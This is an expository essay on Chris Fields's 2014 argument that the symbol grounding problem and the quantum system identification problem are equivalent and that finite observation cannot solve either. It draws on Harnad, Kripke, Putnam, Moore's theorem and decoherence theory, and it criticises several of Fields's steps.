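# Chris Fields on the equivalence of symbol grounding and quantum system identification

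## The two problems: what symbols mean and which system was measured

*Equivalence of the Symbol Grounding and Quantum System Identification Problems* (2014) is a paper by Chris Fields about two problems, one from cognitive science and artificial intelligence and the other from physics. The symbol grounding problem is how the symbols inside a system, such as a brain or a computer, can mean something without an outside interpreter to supply the meaning. The quantum system identification problem is how to determine which physical system an experimenter's recorded measurement outcome describes. Fields argued that solving either problem requires solving the other, and that no finite amount of observation can solve them.

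The paper appeared on 27 February 2014 in the journal *Information* (volume 5, issue 1, pages 172–189), in a special issue on the "Physics of Information". It continued Fields's earlier work on observers. In *If physics is an information science, what is an observer?* (2011), Fields argued that an observer in an ordinary laboratory must already have enough information about the system under study to find it and to recognise the states it can take. Physicists often leave out this requirement and treat an observer as a bare point of view, or as any physical system that interacts with another.

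### Symbols and their meanings

Stevan Harnad gave the grounding problem its classic form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He started from a strict definition of a symbol system: a set of physical tokens (scratches on paper, holes in a tape, events in a computer) and explicit rules for combining them based only on their shapes. A program that replaces "2 + 2" with "4" only needs to match one pattern of marks and produce another. People can interpret the whole system as being about numbers, but their interpretation plays no part in how it works.

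The philosopher John Searle had already used this point against the idea that running a program amounts to understanding. In Searle's "Chinese room", a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings, well enough to pass for a native speaker, but understands none of it. Harnad's own example is trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone. Every entry would lead only to more characters you could not read, so you would never learn what any of them meant. Cryptologists do sometimes decipher ancient languages from texts, but they already have a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thought a purely symbolic model of the mind faces the harder task of learning Chinese from that dictionary as a *first* language.

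Defenders of symbolic models usually replied that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way. Harnad pointed out that finding the right way is close to the whole problem of explaining cognition. He proposed building up from the senses. When someone looks at a horse, it casts a shape on the retina, and the brain forms an analog copy of that shape, an "iconic representation". Comparing these copies is enough to tell two horses apart, but not to call something a horse, because the copies blend into one another and there are far too many of them. Naming requires a "categorical representation", which is the copy filtered down to the features that reliably separate horses from animals one might confuse them with, such as mules and donkeys. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and feedback. The name "horse" then attaches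 to the categorical representation, and other symbols can be grounded by defining them in terms of names that already are. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, "zebra" can be defined as "horse & stripes", and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from that definition.

Harnad held that the connection between the horse, the retina and the learned category is purely causal, so it needs no interpreter. The connection must still begin with a definite object, here the horse, and Fields's argument will apply to this requirement.

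A logician might dismiss the whole question because, on one common view, symbols have meanings only when somebody stipulates them, and talk of "intrinsic" meaning is confused. Fields took this objection seriously, and the paper ends up rather close to it. But he noted that it looks odd from the perspective of cognitive science, because human thoughts surely refer to something whether or not a third party has assigned them a reference.

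### What counts as a solution

Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned Harnad's demand into a test, which they called the zero semantical commitment condition. An artificial agent has to work out the meanings of its symbols itself, by interacting with its environment and with other agents. Its designers may not build in any meanings, and nobody who already knows the meanings may supply them from outside. The agent can have sensors, motors, memory and learning algorithms, provided that none of these already carries meaning. Fields expressed the same condition by describing two ways an account of meaning can fail. A circular account tacitly assumes the meanings it is supposed to explain, while a regressive account explains them using deeper meanings that it leaves unexplained.

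Harnad's own proposal is Taddeo and Floridi's main example of circularity. They imagined a robot called PERC, with a video camera and neural networks, that is supposed to arrive at categories such as "quadruped animal". If the network learns under supervision, a person has picked the training examples and corrected the answers, so the category is really that person's. If it learns without supervision, the designers still have to build in biases and feature detectors, and somebody must check afterwards whether the structure it found makes sense. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that the model presupposes the abilities it was meant to produce. Their argument seems strong for supervised learning. The point about checking is weaker, because the network has already formed its groupings by the time anyone inspects it, and the inspection doesn't change the network.

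An experiment by Aude Billard and Kerstin Dautenhahn, which Taddeo and Floridi reviewed, is an example of a regressive account. Nine simulated agents share an environment. Eight start with no vocabulary and learn words for coloured patches and for the patches' distance and direction. The ninth is a teacher that knows the whole vocabulary from the start. The learners come to associate the teacher's signals with the states of their own sensors and motors, but the teacher already had the meanings they learn, and the experiment does not explain how the teacher got them.

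Taddeo and Floridi examined eight strategies and concluded that none met their condition. This could mean that the problem is hard or that the condition is too strict. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, took the second view and argued that nothing can meet the condition, including the solution Taddeo and Floridi had proposed in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007). One of his reasons was that, although a species might evolve symbols over many generations for things its members care about, such as food and shelter, this history involves innateness and outside resources, which the condition seems to exclude.

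Fields adopted this condition as the standard for a solution, so "unsolvable" in the 2014 paper means unsolvable by that standard. A reader who finds the standard unreasonable could accept all of the physics and still think that ordinary words have as much grounding as they need.

### Finding out what is in the box

Engineers and computer scientists have paid more attention to system identification than physicists have. For example, an engineer with a sealed device captured from an enemy can press its buttons and read its dials but cannot open it. In cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, such a device is called a black box. Fields (2014), in *Building the Observer into the System*, defined a black box as something about which nobody can have more information, apart from hypotheses, than a finite list of observed inputs and outputs, each a finite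 string of bits.

The engineer wants the box's "machine table", the list of every input-output transition the box can make. For a lamp with one button, the table might have two lines: if the lamp is off, pressing the button turns it on; if it is on, pressing the button turns it off. Finding this full description of a black box is the reverse-engineering form of the system identification problem.

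The lists must be finite because recording each bit takes energy, at least ln 2 × kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An observer with a finite supply of energy can therefore record only finitely many bits.

The reverse problem is to recognise the box that fits a given description. Fields (2019), in *Some Consequences of the Thermodynamic Cost of System Identification*, gave the example of sending Alice into a crowded laboratory to read the result off one particular machine. She might be told to look for a black laptop labelled "data 3", running Linux, with a counter window open. She might also be told that a cable links it to a converter in the third rack from the right wall. However long the instructions are, they are finite. Supposing that Alice can go straight to the right laptop without looking at anything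 else would be circular, because it assumes she has already identified it. She has to search the room and tell the laptop apart from everything else.

To do this more than once, Alice needs some features that stay the same. For a voltmeter, Fields listed size, shape, mass and the layout of the controls and displays. Other features must be able to vary, or the instrument would be useless: where it stands, what its leads touch, how someone has set the controls, and what the display reads. Alice recognises the voltmeter by the fixed features and learns from the variable ones. If the casing changed colour whenever the reading changed, she could no longer use colour to recognise it.

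### The same problem in quantum theory

The voltmeter's *state* is its complete physical condition at one moment. A *degree of freedom* is one independent way the state can vary, such as the position of the needle or the position of the whole instrument along the bench. In classical physics, a list of one number for each degree of freedom specifies the state, and the set of all possible lists is the voltmeter's *state space*.

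Quantum theory replaces this with a *Hilbert space*, which contains combinations of the classical possibilities as well. Suppose, to keep things small, that the needle is the only degree of freedom and that it can rest at just two marks, 0 volts and 5 volts. Classically there are two states. In quantum theory every state of the form

|ψ⟩ = a|0⟩ + b|5⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1

is possible, where a and b are complex numbers. An observer who looks at the needle finds it at 0 with probability |a|² and at 5 with probability |b|².

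Physicists represent the act of looking by a set of *measurement operators*, called a positive operator-valued measure or POVM. Each possible outcome i has one operator Eᵢ and occurs with probability ⟨ψ|Eᵢ|ψ⟩. The operators add up to the identity, so the probabilities add up to one. Here the set has two members, E₀ and E₅.

Much of the argument depends on a point that Fields admitted looks trivial, that an operator acts on one particular Hilbert space. Textbooks write "the position operator" as though there were only one, but a formula for position has no definite meaning unless it specifies whose position it is. Fields compared it to a student who hands in a list of positions and cannot say what was in them, or even whether it was the same thing each time. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) uses a desk and its chair as an example. Observing where the desk is requires an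 operator defined on the desk's Hilbert space, and observing where the chair is requires a different operator. Once a physicist has written down the desk's operator, the question of how anyone identified the desk no longer comes up, because the notation already specifies the desk.

A *decomposition* divides the universe U into a system S and its surroundings, or environment, E:

H_U = H_S ⊗ H_E

The sign ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which pairs each basic state of one part with each basic state of the other. If the needle has two basic states and the surroundings have three, the whole has six. There is more than one way to make the cut. Do the voltmeter's leads belong to the voltmeter or to its surroundings? Quantum theory permits both answers, since

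(H_body ⊗ H_leads) ⊗ H_rest = H_body ⊗ (H_leads ⊗ H_rest)

and the universe on the two sides of the equation is the same.

Quantum theory also allows *entanglement*, in which the state of a whole cannot be split into one state for the voltmeter and another for everything else. An example is a|0⟩|lamp off⟩ + b|5⟩|lamp on⟩. According to Fields, entanglement makes the quantum problem harder than the classical one. Even if an experimenter stipulates where the voltmeter ends, nobody can track that boundary through time by observation.

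Fields assumed *minimal quantum theory*, which has four axioms. A unit vector in a Hilbert space represents the state of an isolated system. That state changes smoothly and deterministically according to the system's energy operator. POVMs represent measurements. Tensor products represent the division of a system into parts. No axiom makes the wave function physically collapse to a single outcome when someone makes a measurement. If this theory is right, nothing is strictly classical, and a voltmeter is as much a quantum system as an electron. Fields acknowledged that it might be wrong. Experiments had put increasingly tight bounds on any departure from it, but they could not yet distinguish it from some rivals, such as Bohmian mechanics and theories with a real, random collapse.

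Fields uses this vocabulary to state the quantum system identification problem. Given a specification of a Hilbert space H_S, a specification of a POVM defined on H_S, or a finite collection of outcomes obtained with such a POVM, "by what finite operational means can an observer ..." This problem has a reverse-engineering form too. How can an observer determine the Hilbert space of a given physical system, and which POVM a given apparatus implements?

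Fields sets a very high standard for success. The experimenter must establish that the object on the bench has all *and only* the degrees of freedom that H_S specifies, each with all and only its permitted values. Several observers must be able to use the same method, and to reuse it later. A technician who takes the right voltmeter off the shelf every morning has not solved the problem in this sense, because she has shown that the instrument matches her description but not that it lacks degrees of freedom she never checked.

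### The shape of the argument

The argument goes in three steps:

1. Each problem requires solving the other. Nobody can tie the words "that voltmeter" to an object without identifying the object, and nobody can identify it without recording and comparing observations in symbols that already mean something.
2. Finite observation cannot solve the quantum problem. Here Fields relied on a theorem about unknown machines that the mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956.
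3. Finite observation therefore cannot solve the symbol grounding problem.

The conclusion needs only one direction of the equivalence. If grounding a symbol requires identifying a quantum system, and finite observation cannot identify one, then finite observation cannot ground the symbol, whether or not identification also requires grounding. A critic who accepts Fields's standard for a solution but wants to rescue grounding can therefore dispute either the claim that grounding requires identification in this strict sense or the claim that such identification is impossible.

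## Why Fields holds that each problem requires solving the other

In *Equivalence of the Symbol Grounding and Quantum System Identification Problems*, Fields called the connection between the two problems straightforward but informal. He tried to make it precise by arguing separately that solving each problem requires solving the other.

### From identification to grounding

The argument that identifying quantum systems requires grounded symbols runs as follows:

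1. A solution to the quantum system identification problem is a method that several observers can use, and can use again later.
2. They can do this only if they can remember the method and tell each other about it. The method must therefore be expressible in finitely many symbols, and so as a finite string of bits.
3. A string that nobody can interpret does not identify anything.
4. The interpretation has to connect the symbols to degrees of freedom that people can manipulate in the laboratory, and not only to other symbols.
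5. Symbols with such an interpretation are grounded, so solving the quantum system identification problem requires solving the symbol grounding problem.

Suppose a physicist predicts that electrons prepared in a certain way will form the striped pattern of a double-slit experiment. To test this, she needs electrons prepared in that way, which usually means finding the apparatus that prepares or detects them and checking that it works. To repeat the experiment, she must find the same apparatus again. Even if she rewrites the theory in the "Heisenberg picture", a version of quantum mechanics in which the operators change over time and the states do not, she still has to find the detector that implements the changing operator.

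In *On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity* (2011), Fields had argued that observers need prior information to find a system because signals reach them from many objects at once, and the signals alone do not show which object each one came from.

I think most readers will accept that an uninterpreted string is useless, but the step from a shared method to a string of symbols is easier to doubt.

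In a 2003 encyclopedia article, Harnad wrote that our brains need the know-how to pick out what a word refers to, but that we need not be able to state the rule they follow. Most people can recognise a friend's voice but could not write down how they do it. Fields also reasoned that recorded outcomes are symbols because they can be encoded as bit strings, but Harnad's definition of a symbol is stricter. A digital photograph of a voltmeter is a finite string of bits, but someone could use it to recognise the voltmeter by resemblance, without the photograph working as a symbol in Harnad's sense.

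Fields answered two other objections to this half of the argument. One is that the terms of physics can get their meanings from ordinary language, since students learn to talk about tables and dials long before they learn to write H_S. Fields replied that this would help only if the grounding of ordinary words were unproblematic, and those words raised the symbol grounding problem in the first place. This seems right, because the objection explains physicists' terms by everyday ones but leaves the everyday ones unexplained, which is the regress that Taddeo and Floridi's condition rules out.

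The other objection is that pointing is enough. Someone can point at an instrument and say "that voltmeter", and if it is unclear whether this includes the leads, pick it up, move it and point again. Infants learn much of their language this way, and some roboticists have built systems that ground symbols similarly. Fields accepted that this works in practice. A solution in principle, though, would require showing that pointing and handling pick out all and only the required degrees of freedom, either in every case or with a well-defined set of exceptions. Fields held that finite observation cannot show this.

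That reply relies on the paper's later impossibility result and on the very high standard Fields set for identification. A parent teaching a child the word "cup" does not need to identify all and only the cup's degrees of freedom. If the lesson still gives the word a definite reference, pointing may solve the symbol grounding problem without solving the quantum system identification problem.

### From grounding to identification

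The argument in the other direction matters more, because the unsolvability of grounding depends on it:

1. Grounding a symbol means relating it to something that is not a symbol, and this relation must hold whether or not anybody interprets it.
2. In the existing proposals, the non-symbols are regularities in the behaviour of physical systems, such as an arm moving along a certain path or a red block sitting on a table.
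3. To avoid circularity, someone must be able to identify these systems independently of the symbols they are supposed to ground.
4. A ground must also last, and people must be able to identify it again. A red block that existed only for an instant could not ground "red block".
5. All physical systems are quantum systems.
6. Identifying a physical system takes observation.
7. Solving the symbol grounding problem therefore requires solving the quantum system identification problem.

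Fields meant this to cover words for processes as well as things. The ground of "move", for example, is an observation, perhaps only a remembered one, of something moving. Fields treated grounding as a relation between a symbol and a set of states of some physical system, so finding a symbol's ground means finding those states.

Fields also expected failures at one problem to show up as failures at the other. Identifying a voltmeter by its size, shape and colour is circular, because it assumes that these classical properties pick out one particular quantum system. Relying on the classical properties of another system that interacts with the voltmeter, such as a camera, leads to a regress, because the camera needs identifying too. These are the two faults that the zero semantical commitment condition excludes.

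Fields conceded that if reality consists only of symbols, the symbol grounding problem is moot, because there are no non-symbols to serve as grounds. Fields mentioned the physicist John Wheeler's slogan "it from bit" and Floridi's "informational structural realism" as views that one could read this way, although Floridi has objected to that reading. But if there were only symbols, observation would just turn symbols into other symbols, and nothing would distinguish doing an experiment from doing a calculation. Even the physicist Christopher Fuchs, who denies that quantum states exist, does not deny that physical systems exist.

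### Reference without identification

Fields offers little defence of the premise that someone must be able to identify a ground, writing that without this ability, the claim that something serves as a ground is "effectively empty". But a word might have a ground even if nobody can show what it is. Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, drew a similar distinction two decades earlier, in reply to the suggestion that grounding is an empirical problem. They argued that the symbol grounding problem is to explain how basic symbols can refer to anything, and that finding out what a particular symbol in a particular organism means is a separate task that presupposes a theory of reference.

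Several philosophers have argued that a word can refer to something its users cannot single out. Their arguments can serve as an objection to Fields, though they were not writing about him. In *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures from 1970, Saul Kripke described a speaker who has heard of Richard Feynman in the marketplace. The speaker knows that Feynman is a famous physicist, but would struggle to distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann and can't remember who first mentioned him. According to Kripke, the speaker still refers to Feynman because the name was passed from person to person along a chain that goes back to Feynman, even if the speaker is mistaken about that chain.

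Fields could answer that somebody, such as Feynman's parents, was able to identify him. Hilary Putnam, who defended a related view in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), gives this answer some support. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but held that his word "elm" still referred to elms. He thought this depended on a division of labour in which other speakers can recognise elms, and that we could hardly use the word if nobody could.

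Putnam's best-known example is an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet, expert or not, could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. A speaker on Earth who points at a glass and says "this is water" means whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and discovering which liquids are the same may take any amount of research. Pointing can therefore give a word its reference long before anyone knows all the relevant properties of the thing.

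Ruth Millikan's teleological theory, which Christiansen and Chater count as a theory of grounding, offers another way for a system to refer to something it cannot identify. On such a theory, what an internal state represents depends on the function it acquired through selection or learning. A frog that snaps at small dark moving objects may be unable to tell a fly from a pellet, but the signal that triggers the snap could still represent food, because catching food helped the frog's ancestors survive. Fields considered a similar case, a robot on Mars whose environment alone determines what counts as success and where failure is quickly fatal. He granted that the resulting meanings might be "as naturalistic as may be achievable", but still required that someone be able to identify their grounds.

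Philosophers have since applied these ideas to language models, which learn from text alone. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagined a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is the false sentence that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Kurt Gödel did. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though the description fits Gödel. Ants whose tracks happened to form the same sentence would say nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen argued that a model's words may be more like Luke's, because the text it learned from has a history leading back to Peano, whether or not the model has any access to that history. They left open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the way this requires. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an inherited causal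 link might not be enough unless the model has also acquired, through learning or selection, functions that involve the world.

Fields briefly answers causal accounts. He argues that assuming a sensor's output is the effect of a particular object violates the zero semantical commitment condition, because testing the assumption "requires precisely the semantic assumption in question". He seems to expect too much of the condition.

 

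Testing what a sensor responds to does not give the agent meanings, just as inspecting a trained network does not give the network any. If the condition did forbid such checks, no account of grounding could meet it under any physics, and the argument would not need quantum theory. The demand for identifiability is also hard to reconcile with Fields's requirement that the grounding relation be a fact independent of observers, since such a fact can hold even when no observer can establish it.

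Still, the causal theories do not meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition for solving the symbol grounding problem. Kripke admitted that his picture assumes that a speaker intends to use a name with the same reference as the person they learned it from. This intention is needed because a causal chain alone does not determine reference. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" has a causal connection to the emperor but isn't talking about him. Explaining reference through an intention to refer looks like the circularity that the condition excludes.

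It can also be unclear which thing a causal link picks out. Christiansen and Chater discussed a network that has learned to respond to people but sometimes responds to shadows at night. It may have learned "person" and made a mistake, or it may have correctly learned "person or pattern of shadows". A finite set of training examples fits both. *Externalism without Essentialism* raises a similar worry about naming a kind by sample, since if kinds can overlap, everything in the sample could belong to several at once.

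Fields could use these difficulties to argue that there is no single ground to find, rather than that nobody can find it. The paper contains such an argument, based on decompositional equivalence, the principle that physical dynamics do not depend on how the universe is divided into systems. This is a better reply to Kripke and Putnam than the charge of emptiness, because it doesn't rely on inferring what a word refers to from what people can discover.

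A defender of Fields could also appeal to Harnad, who in 2003 defined grounding as the capacity to pick out what symbols refer to. On this definition, grounding requires identification, but only the everyday sort, such as telling a horse from a donkey. On a causal theory, grounding may not require the speaker to identify anything. For the impossibility result to carry over to grounding, Fields needs grounding to require someone to establish that an object has all and only the degrees of freedom in some Hilbert space, and neither view requires this.

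### What "equivalence" means here

In mathematics and computer science, a proof that two problems are equivalent often gives a procedure for turning any instance of either problem into an instance of the other, so that answering one answers both. Here, one procedure would have to turn the task of grounding "horse" into the task of identifying a particular quantum system, and another would have to do the reverse. Fields gave neither procedure, but argued in prose that solving each problem requires solving the other, which is a weaker result. In *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, Dietrich and Fields (2020) defined equivalence to mean that if either problem is undecidable, so is the other, and they argued for each implication separately.

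The word "requires" is also ambiguous. If it means that each problem must be solved before the other, then neither can be solved, and no theorem about finite observation is needed to show this. Fields did not argue this way, so a more charitable reading is that any complete solution to one problem would include a solution to the other.

Even on that reading, the two halves differ in scope. Finding one voltmeter requires meanings only for the words in its description. A general method for identifying quantum systems would require many more, because on Fields's assumptions every physical thing is a quantum system and physicists' terms depend on ordinary words. But it would not obviously require grounding "seven", "if" or "justice". Fields acknowledged part of this limit, writing that solving the quantum system identification problem would solve "at least a broad instance" of the symbol grounding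 problem, the instance concerning symbols for systems studied in the laboratory. Dietrich and Fields later stated a conditional version, in which the symbol grounding problem is equivalent to identifying objects if what a symbol denotes is a persistent object or a set of them.

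## Why finite observation cannot identify a system

*Equivalence of the Symbol Grounding and Quantum System Identification Problems* bases its claim that finite observation cannot identify a quantum system on Edward Moore's 1956 theorem about ordinary machines with buttons and displays.

### Moore's theorem

Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. Each state has a fixed output, and the current state and the experimenter's input determine the next state. Moore's second theorem is that for any such machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. This is true even if the experimenter has several copies of the machine or can reset it, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* calls a "multiple experiment".

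The proof starts from a list of every transition that the experiments produced. This list might be the complete table of a small machine, or part of the table of a larger machine with any number of additional states that the experiments never reached.

Suppose a machine with one button and a display has shown 0 for 1,000 readings in a row. It may have a single state that always shows 0, or it may have 1,001 states in a line, of which the first 1,000 show 0 and the last shows 1. Both machines fit the whole record, but after the next press the first would show 0 and the second would show 1. Real devices can behave like the larger machine, and Fields mentioned alarm clocks and time bombs. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a two-button version in which the "1" button turns a light on and the "0" button turns it off, except that pressing "1" four times in a row does something different,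 which you could miss in an hour of experimenting.

Fields pointed out that the theorem is one-sided. Observations can establish that a system has certain degrees of freedom, which puts a lower limit on the size of its state space, but not that it has no others.

### What a limit on the number of states would change

Suppose the experimenter knows that the one-button machine has at most n states. During the first n readings, it either passes through n different states or returns to one it has already been in. If all the readings are 0, then either every state it has shows 0 or it is in a loop of states that all show 0, so it will show 0 forever. A thousand zeros therefore prove that the machine will always show 0 if the limit is 1,000 states or fewer, but not if the limit is 1,001, for which the machine above is a counterexample.

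Other records can take longer. A machine with at most two states that has shown 0 and then 1 might return to 0 or stay at 1, so the experimenter needs a third reading. In general, 2n − 1 readings fix all the later output. Two candidate machines with at most n states each can be treated as one machine with at most 2n states. These states can be grouped by the output they show now, and the groups then split by the output after each further press. Once a press splits no group, no later press will. Unless all the outputs are the same, there are at least two groups at the start, and there are never more than 2n, so the splitting ends within 2n − 2 presses. Two candidates that agree on the resulting 2n − 1 readings will therefore always agree. This is a case of a result in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, that an experiment of length r − 1 is enough to tell apart any two distinct states of an r-state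 machine.

Engineers rely on assumed limits on a system's number of states. *Model Learning*, an article on inferring how software behaves by testing it, notes that no finite number of tests can confirm a model, but that a complete finite set of tests exists if one assumes such a limit.

In a 2016 paper, Fields argued that an observer inside the world cannot get a limit of this kind by observation. He used the paper's "no-boundary theorem", which states that if the observable world contains a black box, then that world is itself a black box. Fields reasoned that if the world were not a black box, it would have to contain something observable, such as the phase of the Moon, that makes no difference to the box. But to know that the Moon's phase makes no difference, the observer would have to know something about the box's complete machine table, which Moore's theorem rules out.

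This proof confuses what is true with what anyone can know. The Moon may make no difference to the box even if nobody can establish this. The argument does show that finite observation can never prove a box to be isolated. That is most of what Fields needs, because a limit on the states inside the casing is not much help if something outside it may also affect the display. The argument doesn't rule out learning of a limit from another source, such as the machine's designer. Fields could reply that the designer must first recognise the box as the one she built, which is the identification problem again.

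In 2020, Dietrich and Fields argued from the limits of memory instead. They stipulated that the environment is open and larger than the agent, which is sensible for a robot exploring the sea floor. A finite agent can devote only part of its states to memory, so it cannot represent the whole of such an environment. They concluded that it cannot determine the environment's size either. This last step is less convincing, because recording a number takes much less memory than representing that many things. Twenty bits are enough to record a limit of a million states. The agent's real difficulty is the one Moore identified, that no finite set of observations would justify the number.

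*Separability, Contextuality, and the Quantum Frame Problem* (2023) acknowledges that the earlier reasoning amounts to a "large environment" assumption. It gives another proof that does not explicitly rely on that assumption. This proof is based on contextuality, which means that a measurement's result depends on what else the observer measures.

Fields had also argued in 2019 that identification fails even in a finite world. An observer who assumes nothing about where a system is must, in the limit, check every degree of freedom in the world to see whether it belongs to the system. The energy cost approaches

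d_W × c × kT

where d_W is the dimension of the world's state space and c × kT is the cost of recording one bit. The size of the system does not appear in the formula. All of this energy ends up in the world as heat, and the search eventually disturbs the very features that the observer was using to recognise the system. You can identify your laptop by its scratches, but not by examining every atom in it. This is a limit on resources, and it would remain even if somebody told the observer how many states the world has.

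### From machines to quantum measurements

The 2014 paper applies Moore's theorem to quantum theory. An observer records a finite sequence of outcomes, such as 0 volts, 5 volts, 5 volts. Fields treated these outcomes as successive states of a finite machine. By Moore's theorem, the sequence cannot identify that machine, and Fields inferred that it cannot identify the POVM that produced the outcomes either. Without identifying the POVM, the observer cannot identify the Hilbert space it acts on, and so cannot identify the system.

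This argument has gaps. Moore's machines are deterministic, whereas a POVM gives only probabilities. The theorem does apply to any finite record, because some deterministic machine could have produced it, but POVMs need a separate argument. An observer can also know the Hilbert space without knowing the POVM. For example, a physicist might be sure that a detector responds to the spin of a particular electron but unsure which direction of spin it measures.

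The conclusion survives, because there is a more direct way to reach it. Let Eᵢ be the operators of a POVM on H_S, and let φ be a further degree of freedom that the measurement ignores. Then the operators Eᵢ ⊗ I, where I is the identity on the Hilbert space of φ, are a POVM on the larger space, and

Tr[ρ(Eᵢ ⊗ I)] = Tr[ρ_S Eᵢ]

for every outcome i. Here ρ represents the joint state of S and φ, ρ_S represents the state of S alone, and Tr (the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries) turns each product into a probability. The probabilities on the two sides are equal whatever the state. Even an infinite run of outcomes would not reveal whether the measured system was S or S together with φ. Fields had made this point in words in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, and it seems a better basis for the result than Moore's theorem.

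Knowing a limit on the number of states also helps less when outputs are probabilistic. If the one-button machine shows 1 at random, once in a thousand presses on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 presses will all show 0. An experimenter who assumes a particular Hilbert space can estimate the probabilities more closely by taking more readings, but no finite number of readings will determine them exactly.

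### Interchangeable systems

Fields called the resulting ambiguity *observable-dependent exchange symmetry*. In Fields's example, an observer's only instrument is a Geiger counter with an opening 2 cm across. It detects 0.8 per cent of the gamma photons that enter and displays whole numbers of counts per second. According to Fields, it will typically read 3 both at 1 m from a 100-microcurie source of cobalt-60 and at 2 m from a 400-microcurie source of caesium-137. Doubling the distance cuts the radiation reaching the counter to a quarter, but the second source is four times as strong.

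The figures need correcting. A microcurie is 37,000 decays per second, and each decay yields about two gamma photons from cobalt-60 but only about 0.85 on average from caesium-137. The opening catches one photon in 40,000 at 1 m and one in 160,000 at 2 m. The cobalt source would therefore give roughly 89 counts a minute and the caesium source roughly 38, a difference the observer would notice. A caesium source of about 940 microcuries would match the cobalt. Somebody could then swap the two overnight and the observer could not tell from her records, so the principle still holds.

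A further measurement, such as the direction the counter is pointing, might let her distinguish these two sources. But other systems would still give the same results as each other on both measurements. Systems that an observer's measurements cannot distinguish form an equivalence class, and Fields claims that no finite set of measurements can prove that such a class has only one member.

The undetected differences can matter later. A stationary counter cannot distinguish a single fixed source from a uniform bath of gamma rays with the same count rate, but moving the source can change the reading. Fields noted that unnoticed changes in laboratory apparatus have repeatedly led scientists to report surprising phenomena.

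The 2014 paper concludes that a recorded symbol such as "5 volts" can at best refer to an equivalence class of systems, and that nobody can determine the limits of that class. But the source in the laboratory is either cobalt or caesium, regardless of what the observer can find out about it.

### Does physics mark out any systems?

Decompositional equivalence gives Fields a stronger argument, because it suggests that physics supplies no fact about which systems there are. Let Ĥ_U be the energy operator of the universe. (The hat distinguishes it from the Hilbert space H_U.) If degrees of freedom interact only in pairs, Ĥ_U is a sum with one term for each pair:

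Ĥ_U = Σᵢⱼ Ĥᵢⱼ

For any division into a system S and its environment E, one can group these terms as

Ĥ_U = Ĥ_S + Ĥ_E + Ĥ_SE

where the last term is the interaction between the two. For the earlier example of a voltmeter's body B, its leads L and the rest of the universe R, the total is

Ĥ_B + Ĥ_L + Ĥ_R + Ĥ_BL + Ĥ_BR + Ĥ_LR

Ĥ_BL is part of the voltmeter's internal workings if the leads belong to the voltmeter, and part of its interaction with the surroundings if the leads belong to the surroundings. The total Hamiltonian is the same in both cases, so the universe behaves the same way. In *On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity*, Fields argued that physics would be impossible without this symmetry, because an experimenter might then change the laws that govern a system by redrawing its boundary.

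Some divisions can still be more natural than others. The terms add up to the same total however they are grouped, but some are much larger than others. The atoms of a cannonball are bound to each other far more strongly than to the air, so a boundary around the ball cuts few strong interactions, while one through its middle cuts many. The laws do not depend on either boundary, yet they make the ball move as one piece. Fields attributes the preference for some boundaries to us rather than to physics, since living things care about some boundaries, such as their own skins, more than others. This may explain why cannonballs interest us, but it does not explain why they hold together.

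### The dispute over decoherence

Decoherence theory is the main attempt to explain, within minimal quantum theory, why everyday objects look classical. Suppose a voltmeter's needle is in the state a|0⟩ + b|5⟩. Light and air bounce off it differently in its two positions, so the needle and its environment soon reach the joint state

a|0⟩|e₀⟩ + b|5⟩|e₅⟩

where |e₀⟩ and |e₅⟩ are states of the environment. For anyone who measures only the needle, the interference between its two positions is proportional to the overlap ⟨e₀|e₅⟩, which quickly falls almost to zero. The needle then behaves as if it were already at one mark or the other.

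Fields objected that the calculation is circular. A physicist must first separate the needle from its environment and assume that the observer gets information about the needle alone. The usual advice is to choose the "relevant" or "accessible" degrees of freedom, and people make that choice on classical grounds.

Wojciech Zurek, one of the theory's leading developers, conceded much of this. *On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity* quotes a 1998 passage in which he wrote that it was "far from clear" how to define systems given only the Hilbert space and energy operator of everything. He later adopted as an axiom that the universe consists of systems.

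The charge of circularity still seems too broad. Once a physicist has chosen the split, she can calculate which states of the needle survive contact with the environment, a result she did not assume. The calculation explains why we see needles at definite positions and not in combinations of positions, but not why there is a needle to begin with.

Harold Ollivier, David Poulin and Zurek tried to take the choice away from the observer in their "environment as witness" proposal (2004). People usually observe an object indirectly, by intercepting some of the light that has bounced off it, and others can intercept different light carrying the same information. Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek called a property objective if many observers can discover it simultaneously, without prior knowledge of the system, and can agree on it without prior agreement. The wider programme, which explains the classical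 world by this copying of information into many parts of the environment, is called "quantum Darwinism".

Fields replied that, by decompositional equivalence, the environment must carry information about every possible system. A hundred degrees of freedom have about 10³⁰ subsets, including ones that combine half a needle with part of the wall. Any patch of light small enough for an observer to intercept could therefore carry information about any of an enormous number of systems, and the observer has to decide which one. Two observers who each see only their own patch also cannot check that both patches carry copies of information about the same system.

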